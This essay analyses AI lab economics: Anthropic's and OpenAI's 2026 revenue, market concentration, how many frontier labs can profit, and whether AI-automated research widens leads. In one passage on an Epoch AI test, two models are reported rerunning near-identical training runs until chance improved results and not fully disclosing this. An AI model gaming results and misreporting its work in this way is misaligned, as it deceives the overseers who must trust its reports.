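Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 are rare evidence of what happens when a leading lab's models lose some of their edge. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* reported that the company expected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion. Actual revenue was comfortably higher, up 147% from the first quarter. In the third quarter, revenue grew by 45%, to $16.8 billion, according to early figures.

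Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, thinks Anthropic's revenue growth slowed largely because of the models. He says users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive, and Fable had problems with data retention, which can rule a model out for companies with strict privacy rules. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the third quarter. Anthropic's shortage of compute may also have contributed, and no company can more than double its revenue every quarter for long. The slowdown was much milder in dollars than in percentage terms. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by $6.9 billion in the second quarter and by about $5.2 billion in the third.

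But the quarterly total doesn't show that sales were rising only slowly by September. Third-quarter revenue works out at about $67 billion a year, and the run rate at the end of September was about $71 billion. If revenue had grown steadily by 45% over the quarter, the run rate would have reached roughly $81 billion, so much of the apparent growth must have happened before the quarter or early in it. Sales then grew by 14% in October alone, after Anthropic had released Opus 5.5, which Mowshowitz considered clearly the best model available at the time.

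OpenAI's revenue was probably rising quickly while Anthropic's stalled. OpenAI's third-quarter sales were equal to $40 billion a year, but its run rate was close to $50 billion by the end of September. Over the next two months, that run rate barely changed. This would make sense if OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra to win business that might otherwise have gone to Claude, and Anthropic then won some of it back with Opus 5.5.

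The other explanations fit less well. A summer lull should have ended by September, when Anthropic's sales look weakest. Anthropic may have turned away customers who used Claude to train rival models, but those customers brought in only 5–7% of its revenue. A shortage of compute is harder to rule out, because Anthropic paid high prices for extra capacity during the quarter. But even if that short-term capacity cost twice the normal rate, Anthropic had about 30% more compute than in the second quarter. A shortage could explain such slow growth only if Anthropic used much of the increase for research.

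Mowshowitz is probably right that model quality mattered, though the evidence covers only two companies over five months, and run rates and reported revenue don't measure quite the same thing. New capacity may also have contributed to the October rebound. Anthropic's sales slowed but didn't fall. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) had argued that a lead on benchmarks fades within six to twelve months, whereas customers who have built Claude Code into their software systems can't easily replace it. In its weak quarter, Anthropic seems to have missed out on new work more than it lost existing work.

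### Cheaper models and stronger distribution

Many customers have decided they don't need the best model. On OpenRouter, the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 64% of tokens in January 2025 and 62% a year later. By July 2026 their share was 23%, according to Taboga. Use of these models nearly tripled in those six months, but use of all other models grew about sixteenfold.

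The four labs lost less revenue than these shares suggest. If their tokens still cost about five times as much as the others, they kept roughly 60% of the spending in July. That would still be a large drop from the 85% that closed models took in April, even allowing for the few closed models that Taboga's figure leaves out. Zhu found no fall in quality-adjusted prices over the same months, so lower prices can't easily explain the shift. Open-weight models may have become good enough for routine work, or developers may have begun to run agents that use so many tokens that even a modest price difference matters.

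Companies sometimes abandon an expensive model completely. Lindy, an American start-up, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. The choice is harder for banks, hospitals and public bodies, because they need a supplier they can hold responsible. Some are also wary of Chinese suppliers, because Chinese laws require companies to cooperate with the state's intelligence services.

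Kimi K3 shows that sales also depend on a lab's speed and capacity. It scored about as well as Opus 4.8 and was cheaper, but it produced text more slowly than any other model in Taboga's comparison. Within days of the launch, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it couldn't serve them all. A lab that runs out of chips can't collect a premium, however good its model is. Part of what customers pay for the best models may also reflect scarce capacity, and that part would shrink if labs had enough compute to serve everyone.

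Investors evidently thought that a strong product gives some protection. Between 15 and 17 July, as Kimi K3 came out, shares in Z.ai fell by 35% and MiniMax by 17%, while futures tied to the value of Anthropic and OpenAI fell by 2% and 5%. Taboga interprets this to mean that a new rival does much more harm to labs that sell little except a model than to labs with popular products and many customers. Company results and renewed conflict between the US and Iran also affected the market, but neither obviously explains why two Chinese AI labs did so much worse than the rest.

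Distribution can also make up for a weaker model. Google's models were out of favour in the spring of 2026, yet Google reported at its developer conference that year that it was processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month. That is around half of the world total estimated by Borri and colleagues. Google can put its models in front of people who already use its search engine, phones and office software, and many of them will never compare benchmarks. Token counts don't measure revenue, though, and much of this use is probably free.

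### Which work rewards quality

Translation is the clearest example of a limit on how much model quality customers will pay for. Demirer and colleagues used a sample of requests, which OpenRouter sorts by subject, to compare the models people chose for each kind of work in late 2025. On a scale where the best model scored above 0.7, the models chosen for translation averaged 0.32 and those for trivia averaged 0.37. Much better models were available, but users didn't think they were worth the price. Translation users paid an average of $0.17 per million input tokens.

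Programmers wanted better models than other users did. Their average score was 0.51, the highest of any category, and the most popular coding model changed soon after each new Claude release. But they still often used models that weren't the best. In the autumn of 2025, for example, many moved to Grok Code Fast 1, which xAI promoted for its speed and low price. Across all kinds of work, 90% of tokens went to models that scored about 0.6 or less.

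People don't always pay more for work that seems harder. On OpenRouter, users who wanted to improve websites' search rankings paid $1.40 per million input tokens, while those doing legal work paid $0.16. Search rankings are a contest in which a small advantage could be worth a lot, so the high price makes sense. Legal disputes are contests too, but law firms with demanding cases probably buy AI elsewhere, and the legal requests on OpenRouter may be mostly bulk document processing.

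Increasing returns look most plausible for coding and other work that customers can hand over to agents. Requests in which a model uses outside tools, a rough measure of agent work, grew from almost none of OpenRouter's tokens in 2024 to about half by April 2026. In the latest figures, according to OnlyCFO, the business customers Anthropic had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much in total, even after subtracting those who left. List prices hardly rose, so nearly all of this increase must have come from customers using the models more or moving to more expensive ones. If customers respond to a better model mainly by giving it more work, the price per token alone will understate what the improvement was worth.

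That ninefold increase doesn't prove that returns are increasing. Over the same year, Anthropic improved Claude Code, became much better known and added a lot of compute, while its customers learned how to use agents. A few huge accounts can also skew a company average. Demirer and colleagues point out that the ideal experiment would give a new model to a random subset of users. Both groups would have the same product, brand and capacity, so any difference in spending would be due to the model. A lab could run this experiment on its own customers, but outside economists can't.

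## Is there room for more than one lab at the frontier?

A growing market usually attracts more sellers. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate has grown about twentyfold in two years, but the number of labs near the frontier has hardly increased. Industrial economics offers an explanation, which can also be used to estimate roughly how many labs can afford to compete there.

### Why a bigger market may not fit more labs

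Every seller has sunk costs, which it can't recover if it leaves the market. Where technology sets these costs, as with a factory of a standard size, a larger market can support more factories. But where buyers reward quality, and quality comes from spending on research or advertising, firms choose how much to sink. *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (Sutton, 1991) calls these chosen costs endogenous. When the market grows, a better product can win more revenue, so each firm spends more on quality, and this spending absorbs revenue that might have supported new entrants. *Natural Oligopolies* (Shaked and Sutton, 1983) had already shown that competition on quality can cap the number of firms.

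Berry and Waldfogel tested the idea on American cities in *Product Quality and Market Size* (2003). A restaurant improves its food mostly by spending more on each meal, and larger cities have a wider range of restaurants, each with a small share of the market. A newspaper improves by spending more on reporting, which costs the same however many people read it. Larger cities have better daily newspapers, but the market isn't split among more of them.

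Training a model is like producing a newspaper, because the cost doesn't depend on the number of users. But a model can also give better answers if it reasons for longer or tries a problem several times, which raises the cost of each answer, just as better ingredients raise the cost of each meal in a restaurant. The more quality depends on inference, the weaker Sutton's limit becomes.

A simple version of Sutton's model explains the limit on the number of labs. Customers spend a total of S on AI, N equal labs share the market, and each lab spends F on the quality of its AI model. If the labs compete by choosing how much to supply, each earns S/N² after paying to serve its customers. If F were fixed, labs could enter until S/N² fell to F, so the market would support √(S/F) labs, and a market four times as large would support twice as many.

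When labs choose F themselves, each spends until the last dollar on quality brings back exactly one dollar. Let k again measure how strongly value responds to compute, so that ten times the compute makes a model 10^k times as valuable. Each lab then spends

F = 2kS(N − 1)²/N³

and can cover this out of S/N² only if

(N − 1)²/N ≤ 1/(2k)

The size of the market has cancelled out, and only k matters.

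| k | Largest number of labs that can cover their costs |
|---|---|
| 0.155 (from the Chinchilla scaling law) | 5 |
| 0.25 | 3 |
| 0.5 (from the recent growth in task length) | 2 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1 |

With k at 0.5 and a market of $130 billion a year, two labs would each earn $32.5 billion before research costs and spend about $16 billion of it on research. If a third lab joined, each would earn $14 billion but would want to spend $19 billion on research to keep up. Doubling the market would double all these figures, so the third lab would still lose money.

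In the model, all customers care equally about quality. *Natural Oligopoly with an Unlimited Number of Firms* shows that if buyers differ enough in what they will pay for quality, the number of firms grows with the market. AI customers differ a great deal in this way. For example, some choose weak AI models for translation. A limit of two to five labs is therefore more plausible for the top of the market than for the whole market.

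The record since 2024 is consistent with this. In November 2024, the four highest-ranked labs were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. If sunk costs were fixed, a market twenty times larger would support about 18 labs. Instead, Meta has come close to those four, and Moonshot has on at least some measures, while OpenAI and Anthropic's combined spending on compute has risen from about $9 billion in 2024 to around $90 billion a year. Entry below the frontier has been easy. The OECD counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024, but still calls the market highly oligopolistic. Two years is a short test, though, and investors are covering some labs' losses, so fewer labs may be able to cover their own costs than are now competing.

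### Natural monopoly or cheap imitation

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, take seriously the possibility that AI will become a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. As the cost of a frontier model rises, a market of a given size can support fewer labs. The market is growing too, and they could not tell whether it or the cost would grow faster. If Sutton is right, neither should grow faster than the other for long, because labs spend more when they expect more revenue.

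Korinek and Vipra's paper shows how quickly a lead can disappear. When they wrote the first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 labs had surpassed the original GPT-4, and xAI had gone from its founding to third place in 17 months. They warn that early competition among digital platforms was also fierce, until mounting losses drove most of them out and the survivors earned monopoly profits. But network effects helped those survivors, since people join a social network because others are on it. A ChatGPT user gains little when someone else signs up.

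In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) add that user data now matters less for training than well-designed environments in which models practise tasks. They also argue that fixed costs are small relative to the size of the market, comparing a speculative estimate of $1 billion for training GPT-5 with OpenAI's expected 2025 revenue of more than $13 billion. The comparison understates fixed costs because it counts only one training run. Anthropic devoted at least $5.9 billion of compute to research and internal use in the first half of 2026, equal to more than a third of its revenue.

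Goldstein and Salib's other argument is better. If the cost of laying railway track had halved every eight months, they argue, a rival could have waited a few years, built a similar line for a fraction of the price and undercut the first. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model for just over $5 million, while GPT-4 had cost over $100 million. The $5 million leaves out the research behind V3, but Goldstein and Salib reply that others can now reuse that research. This makes it cheap to enter about six months behind the frontier, but not at the frontier itself.

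### When leaders pull away and when followers leapfrog

Economists have studied similar contests as patent races, in which firms spend on research and the first to succeed takes most of the profit. Suppose a lab alone at the frontier earns $10 billion a year, while two labs there would earn $3 billion each. A follower would gain $3 billion a year by catching up, but the leader would lose $7 billion, so the leader has more reason to spend. Gilbert and Newbery used this reasoning in 1982 to explain why monopolies can last.

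If the next breakthrough will make existing models worthless, the leader has less reason than a follower to hurry toward it. Suppose it will earn $15 billion a year for whichever lab gets there first. The follower would gain all $15 billion, while a leader already earning $10 billion would gain only $5 billion. Kenneth Arrow described this effect in 1962, and it makes the follower more likely to overtake the leader.

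Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole showed in 1983 that when progress is steady and everyone can see who is ahead, even a slight lead can make a follower give up, because the leader can match anything the follower does. Followers keep trying when an unexpected discovery could put them ahead.

AI progress has come partly from scaling up compute and partly from new methods. Scaling is steady, and huge data centres are hard to hide, which favours the richest lab. New methods arrive less predictably, and a good one can make up for a threefold gap in compute but not a hundredfold one. This is probably why the lead has passed among a few well-funded labs but never reached a very poor one.

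Leaders in AI also have good reason to keep improving their models, since most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models less than six months old. Korinek and Vipra observed that OpenAI several times released an update shortly after another lab had taken first place. If leaders keep improvements in reserve, a newcomer could spend billions to reach the top and stay there for only a few weeks. A lab could hold a more lasting lead if its models speed up its own research.

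### Amodei's case for three or four profitable labs

In the February interview with Patel, Amodei predicted that AI would end up like cloud computing, with three or perhaps four main firms and profits that are neither huge nor zero. A newcomer might need $100 billion as well as rare expertise, and its arrival would reduce the profits that attracted it. He also expected AI models to differ more than cloud services do, because each is good at different things, even within coding.

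Amodei described the result as a Cournot equilibrium. In Cournot competition, a few firms each choose how much to produce. Each knows that producing more will lower the price, so they all hold back and keep some profit. In Bertrand competition, firms set prices instead. If their products are identical and they can serve everyone, even two firms will undercut each other until the price just covers the cost of serving one more customer.

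In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur think that selling access to models is close to the Bertrand case, because the best models perform similarly, the labs have similar costs, and customers can switch easily. They calculate that at a net margin of 5%, labs would need $16–32 trillion of revenue a year to recover $4–8 trillion of investment over five years. They point out that high entry costs haven't made airlines very profitable. Cloud companies escaped thin margins by making it hard for customers to leave, for instance by charging them to move their data out. Narayanan and Kapur expect AI labs to do something similar with products that become part of a customer's daily work.

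So far, Anthropic's prices look nothing like Bertrand competition. The company kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026 after paying to serve customers. One reason may be that labs order compute a year or more before they use it. In economic theory, firms that commit to limited capacity before setting prices can earn Cournot profits even if their products are identical. But this protection would weaken if compute became plentiful, as Narayanan and Kapur expect.

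Cournot competition alone doesn't explain such a high margin either. In the simple model above, the margin after the cost of serving customers is 1/N with N labs, or 33% with three and 25% with four. Scarce chips, differences between models or customers' reluctance to switch must account for the rest.

Amodei used two invented examples to show how labs could make money. In the first, a lab pays $100 billion a year for compute. Half of it serves customers and brings in $150 billion, the other half goes to research, and the lab makes a profit of $50 billion. Its margin after serving customers is 67%. If m is this margin and r is the share of compute that goes to research, revenue per dollar of compute is

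(1 − r)/(1 − m)

so the lab covers its compute bill whenever r is smaller than m.

Competition pushes labs to put more of their compute into research, which raises r. Patel argued that if AI was advancing quickly, labs should put more than half of their compute into research and give up the profit. Amodei answered that diminishing returns keep r moderate. Moving another $20 billion of compute to research would give the lab only 1.4 times as much research compute, which is worth about one month of progress if effective compute grows 50-fold a year. The lab would also lose $60 billion in revenue, turning its $50 billion profit into a $10 billion loss.

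Anthropic put about two thirds of its compute into research and internal use in the first half of 2026, yet its revenue still exceeded its compute spending because its margin was so high. If competition pushed that margin down to 33%, Anthropic would lose 50 cents on every dollar it spent on compute with the same split. OpenAI, which serves many people for free, spends over two dollars for each dollar it earns, so a market with three or four profitable labs is still a forecast.

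The second example shows how a lab can lose money while each of its models makes a profit. A model costs $1 billion to train. The next year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so it earns $2 billion over its life. But in that same year the lab spends $10 billion training a successor, so the company loses $7 billion. Amodei expected these losses to end when training budgets level off. He thought they would level off because compute can't keep tripling every year in an economy that grows by 10–20%, his guess for growth with advanced AI. In his example, the company would make a profit if its training budget grew less than threefold a year. Training costs have been growing about 3.5-fold a year.

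The successor also needs enough customers. Suppose k is 0.5 and demand doesn't grow for any other reason. A model that costs ten times as much to train would then bring in only 3.2 times the revenue, or $12.6 billion. After paying a quarter of that to run it, the lab would have $9.5 billion, less than the $10 billion it spent on training. Each model keeps paying for itself only if demand grows nearly as fast as training costs do.

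Patel objected that a lab can't count its current model as a separate business, because it has to train the next one to keep its customers. A lab that stopped training new models would earn good margins for perhaps two months, until rivals had something better. On this view, labs make money only while they keep improving, so the industry can never settle into steady profits. Amodei disagreed because, in other industries, a small number of firms with different products can keep their margins.

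Patel is right about the premium for rank. If the frontier stopped moving, open-weight labs that are now about four months behind would soon offer the same quality. Entry costs would also fall, because better methods keep making each level of capability cheaper to reach. The part of the margin that comes from differences between models and the trouble of switching could survive. Anthropic's weak third quarter, when sales slowed but didn't fall, suggests that this part is worth something. Amodei's steady state therefore depends much more on differentiation than on the $100 billion cost of entry.

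### How concentrated the market is

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which adds the squares of each seller's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce it. American agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

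Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated a concentration score of 1,149 for the use of AI models on OpenRouter on 20 July 2026, when the largest provider had 19% of the tokens. Cloud computing, the industry Amodei compares AI models with, scored 1,410, and three companies hold 63% of that market. By this measure, AI models are less concentrated than cloud computing.

| Market | What the shares measure | HHI | Equivalent number of equal sellers | Source |
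|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI, end of 2023 | Spending, counting Microsoft's sales as OpenAI's | At least 4,800 | 2 | Korinek and Vipra |
| Models on OpenRouter, April 2026 | Spending | About 3,300 | 3 | Borri and colleagues |
| Models on OpenRouter, July 2026 | Tokens | 1,149 | 9 | Akimitsu |
| Cloud computing, 2025 | Revenue | 1,410 | 7 | Akimitsu |
| Advanced chip packaging, 2025 | Market share | 8,100 | 1 | Akimitsu |

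The two OpenRouter scores differ so much mainly because cheap models process many tokens but earn little money. Spending is the more useful measure for a lab deciding whether it can afford the frontier. But OpenRouter is only a small part of the market, so neither score describes the whole market. Akimitsu's method also omits the squares of the smallest providers' shares, so the score of 1,149 is a lower bound.

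An index of model sellers also leaves out the suppliers they share. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications*, points out that several apparently separate models may run on the same company's cloud or chips. TSMC does about 90% of the advanced packaging that AI chips need. Labs may therefore depend on very few suppliers even when customers have plenty of models to choose from.

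A single score also doesn't show how secure the leaders are. The OECD found that developers typically keep a place among the best models at a given price for only a few months. A market with three main sellers can still be very competitive if a fourth could replace one of them next year.

### Where a poorer lab can fit

A lab with somewhat less capital can compete as an equal, as Anthropic did against OpenAI. But matching the leader's quality isn't enough to make a profit. In a model by Shaked and Sutton (1982), firms that offer the same top quality compete away all their profit, while firms with distinct qualities can both earn money. Anthropic avoided a pure price war partly by being especially good at coding. To compete as an equal, a lab needs a strength of its own and perhaps at least a third of the leader's compute.

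Specialising in a smaller field costs less, and several labs have tried it. tmychow, in *The Intelligence Consolidation*, lists Magic, which focused on very long inputs, Cohere on business search, Mistral on privacy and customised models, and Adept on using software tools. None has become a frontier leader. Specialists are at a disadvantage because a general-purpose model serves many fields, so its maker can spread the cost of training over all of them, while a specialist has to recover its costs from one. A general lab can also enter that field with its next release. Coding worked for Anthropic because the market is enormous and Anthropic kept building general models. A narrower specialist is safer where it has something a general lab can't easily get, such as private data or a government customer that wants a domestic supplier.

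The third option is to stay about six months behind and charge much less. Goldstein and Salib's argument about cheap imitation is most convincing here, and many customers would accept older quality at a lower price. But the low cost of entry also attracts other labs. Korinek and Vipra interpret Meta's early decision to give away its Llama models as an example of competition pushing the price of models behind the frontier to zero. China's leading labs, which mostly sell cheaper models, earn far less than OpenAI and Anthropic. A lab in this position may find plenty of users, but to make a profit it needs lower costs than the other followers, and it also has to compete with the leaders' own cheap models.

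## Does a lead grow faster if powerful AI is close?

A leading lab can use its best model to help build the next one. If that model is better at AI research than anything its rivals have, its successor arrives sooner and helps even more with the model after that. At the extreme, AI systems would design and train their own successors without human help, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* draws the usual conclusion that the first company to automate AI research stands to gain a decisive advantage.

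The leading labs plan on this basis. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to create its successor with no human involvement, according to Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself*. According to thezvi's paraphrase of Anthropic's prospectus, the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Both companies need investors who believe in fast progress, so these statements are better evidence of what they intend than of what will happen.

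### The same lag but a wider gap

Each month of lag matters more when progress is faster. If effective compute grows 14-fold a year, a lab that is three months ahead has about 1.9 times its rival's effective compute (14^0.25). At three times that pace, the same lead gives it about 7 times its rival's effective compute (14^0.75). The table also gives the equivalent gaps on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, and in the task length METR measures, which has been doubling every 131 days.

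| Pace of progress | Effective compute, leader to follower | Index gap | Task length, leader to follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 1.9 times | 3.5 points | 1.6 times |
| Twice today's | 3.7 times | 7 points | 2.6 times |
| Three times today's | 7.2 times | 10.5 points | 4.3 times |

But the lag may not stay at three months. If every lab gets the faster research tools on the same day, for instance because anyone can buy them, the earlier formula, T = ln R / ln g, applies to both labs at the new pace. A tenfold gap in compute, which is a lag of 10.5 months at 14-fold yearly growth, would be a lag of only 3.5 months at triple the pace. The gap in effective compute would stay at tenfold.

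If each lab's speed depends instead on its own best model, a follower that is three months behind and has similar resources goes through the same acceleration as the leader three months later. The lag stays constant while the gap in capability widens. The lag grows only if the leader also turns its lead into other advantages, such as more chips, better staff or tighter secrecy.

So the argument holds only if the leader has tools that its rivals lack. Second Thoughts described this as beginning in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's engineers could use Mythos and almost nobody outside the company could. OpenAI and Anthropic had pulled ahead before AI tools helped much with research, so their initial lead had other causes.

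### Chips or ideas

AI research needs labour, which produces ideas, code and analysis, and it needs compute for experiments. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt to combine them:

research speed = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour here means how fast the researchers work, including any help from AI. If two labs' researchers are equally productive, a lab with 1.5 times its rival's compute does research 1.2 times as fast, and a lab with ten times the compute does it 2.8 times as fast. To keep up, researchers at the lab with less compute would have to be 1.4 times as productive as their rivals in the first case and 6.6 times as productive in the second.

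METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) suggests how much of that a better model could supply. In this pilot, people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which came out four months later. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. If all research labour sped up this much, a lab with Fable 5 would keep pace with a rival that had Opus 4.6 and twice the compute. The true advantage is probably smaller, because a script's running time is unusually easy to measure and improve. Still, a model four months ahead could plausibly outweigh OpenAI's 1.5-fold lead in chips over Anthropic at the end of 2025, though it could not outweigh a tenfold lead.

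Automation also lets a lab buy labour with chips. In mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day at list prices. By October that had risen to $2,400, according to the November update of OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, and the heaviest tenth of users used $23,000 or more. Over a working year, $2,400 a day comes to about $600,000, well above a junior research scientist's pay. A lab that runs its own model pays much less than list price and, on Anthropic's margins, might pay 15 cents on the dollar, although it can't use the same chips to serve customers.

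If agents did all the labour, a lab with ten times the compute could run ten times as many of them. Its research would then be up to ten times as fast, instead of 2.8 times. The real figure would be lower, because ten agents working side by side get less done than one agent working ten times as fast. A poorer lab's model would need to do up to 66 times the work per chip to make up the difference. A better model therefore helps a poorer lab most while people still do much of the research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* predicts that once AI systems build their successors, compute and the discovery of more efficient methods will determine the pace of progress.

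It is also uncertain whether the loop could speed up without more chips. When AI software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research labour, but the next doubling is usually harder to find. Under Kwa's formula, twice the labour with the same compute raises research speed only 1.46-fold, so progress accelerates only if each doubling takes less than 1.46 times as much research as the one before. Modellers often express this as a parameter r, the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. The loop accelerates if r is above 1 when research depends only on labour, or above about 1.8 when it also depends on a fixed stock of chips.

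Nobody has a reliable value for r. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, think the debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise, and they want experiments to settle it.

### How much AI speeds up research now

Anthropic published the most detailed figures in June 2026. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May, up from a few per cent before Claude Code appeared in early 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the survey figure is somewhat too high and that the eightfold figure overstates the productivity gain.

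Kwa tried to estimate how much research speeds up when researchers produce eight times as much code. If they used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps only with coding, their output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, partly because AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. By the formula above, that makes research as a whole 1.7 times as fast. AI also tends to write longer code for the same job, which would lower the estimate, while any help with planning or analysis would raise it. Anthropic had said in April that AI was still well short of doubling the pace of the company's progress, which is consistent with the 1.7 figure.

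OpenAI's researchers put a lower value on their agents. They were asked how much of their team's compute they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months and, in a separate question, how much of its staff. The median answers were 30% of the compute and 40% of the staff. By Kwa's formula, losing that much compute would slow research by 15%, and losing that many staff would slow it by 24%. This implies that the agents make research only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast as it would be without them. The answers are guesses about a hypothetical trade, but people who use the agents all day should have some idea of their worth.

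Only the part of this speed-up that rivals don't share adds to a lead. Anthropic's code output per person was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026, when staff were using Mythos Preview. Kwa's method implies that this increase made research about 1.26 times as fast as a few months earlier. If Anthropic had Mythos for four months before anyone else had a comparable tool, it gained about one extra month of progress at the earlier pace. That estimate is generous, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 during that time and many engineers thought it was as good as the publicly available Claude models.

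AI does best on research tasks with a clear score. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up the code for training a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In another project, Claude agents worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best possible ones, using about $18,000 of compute, while two researchers closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

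Epoch AI set a harder test in October (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a better method for the later stages of training. The target was a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a generous reading that ignores how much it slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real gain. Both models reran nearly identical training runs until chance made the results look better, and neither fully disclosed this in its write-up. Someone would therefore have to check all such work, which would use up part of the time the agents save.

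Newer models that probably remembered the human method did better but still didn't match it, so they had trouble carrying out a new idea as well as coming up with one. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies and points out that most benchmarks test only narrow tasks with easily checked results.

Anthropic replies that brilliant new ideas are rare and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That describes much engineering work fairly, but researchers still need judgement about what to try next. At 129 points where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, Mythos Preview suggested a better next step 64% of the time. Where the researcher had chosen well, Claude models suggested a better step only about 20% of the time.

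These tests may soon be out of date. Between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are getting harder to measure. For now, the leading labs seem to do research between 1.2 and 1.7 times as fast as they would without AI. Since several labs have similar tools, this has probably barely changed their relative positions.

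### A forecast from 2023

Anthropic made a version of this argument to investors when it had almost no revenue. In a pitch deck that TechCrunch reported on in 2023, the company described a future model that could begin to automate large parts of the economy, and said that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

So far, no company has left all the others behind. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each held or shared first place on at least one index in 2026. Meta came close to them after Llama 4 failed, and Moonshot, a far poorer lab, was only about five months behind with Kimi K3.

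However, Anthropic wrote "companies", in the plural, and "anyone" may have meant newcomers. On that reading the forecast looks more accurate, because no new lab has taken the lead from those three. But self-improving AI doesn't explain this, since the labs built their lead mostly with money, chips and staff, before AI could contribute much to research. The "subsequent cycles" have barely begun, so the forecast won't be properly tested until the models of 2027 and later.

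The deck's other numbers are a reason for caution. Anthropic expected its model for automating the economy to need about 10^25 operations of training compute. GPT-4, already on sale in 2023, had used about twice that, and it did not automate the economy.

### Money that arrives too late

Short timelines change which money counts. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by Gan (2026), contains a model of AI takeoff that can show how much. The takeoff period starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability F rises from 0 to 1 over this period at the rate

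dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^0.5

K is a lab's compute, which doubles every six months, and x is the share that goes to research. Because of the square root, four times the research compute only doubles the pace. φ(F) is the help the lab gets from its own AI, which grows tenfold between start and finish. A lab that puts half its compute into research takes 18 months to finish, but makes half of its progress in the last three. The 18 months is an assumption that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

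The labs in Gan's paper are identical, but its equations also work for unequal ones. The table assumes that a poorer lab starts level with two richer rivals, spends the same share of its compute on research and learns nothing from them. In the last column, the lab that becomes the commercial leader wins a "prize", and finishing earlier improves a lab's chances of winning it.

| Poorer lab's compute, relative to each rival | Months behind at the finish | Its capability when the rivals finish | Its chance of the prize |
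|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0 | 1.00 | 33% |
| Two thirds | 2.3 | 0.58 | 30% |
| A third | 6.7 | 0.32 | 23% |
| A tenth | 15.1 | 0.15 | 14% |

The lab with a third of the compute finishes less than seven months after its rivals, but when they finish it is only a third of the way to the finish. If AI's help with research did not grow and the rivals still took 18 months, the lab would finish just as late but would be 58% of the way when they finished. These lags are longer than the earlier estimates because this lab gets no benefit from anyone else's research.

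A lab might also start with a third of its rivals' compute and catch up later. If it matches their compute after six months, it finishes one month behind them. If matching them takes a year, it finishes 2.4 months behind, and if it takes 18 months, 4.2 months behind. In the 18-month case, its rivals have already finished when the new chips arrive, so the chips can only reduce how late the lab finishes.

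Much of the industry's capital would arrive too late for a takeoff this soon. Anthropic has about $901 billion of commitments, but only about $130 billion (14%) falls due by March 2028, when OpenAI hopes to have its automated researcher. Anthropic could use its cash to buy some short-term compute, but most new data centres would be finished too late. This makes Patel's objection to cautious ordering much stronger, because a lab that orders too little now can't fix the mistake in time.

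A poor lab is in a worse position. Anthropic took about two years to become rich after its first lead in mid-2024. Another lab can't repeat that within 18 months, however good its next model is. But if powerful AI is ten years away, today's contracts will matter much less than the ability to keep raising money.

### Copying can speed up too

The same AI that speeds up the leader's research can help a follower copy it. CORE-Bench tests whether AI systems can reproduce the results of published papers when given the original code and data. In 2024, they succeeded about 20% of the time, and fifteen months later they had almost solved the benchmark. Copying a new method from its description is harder. In a separate experiment, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the human paper, and the model still couldn't match the original result.

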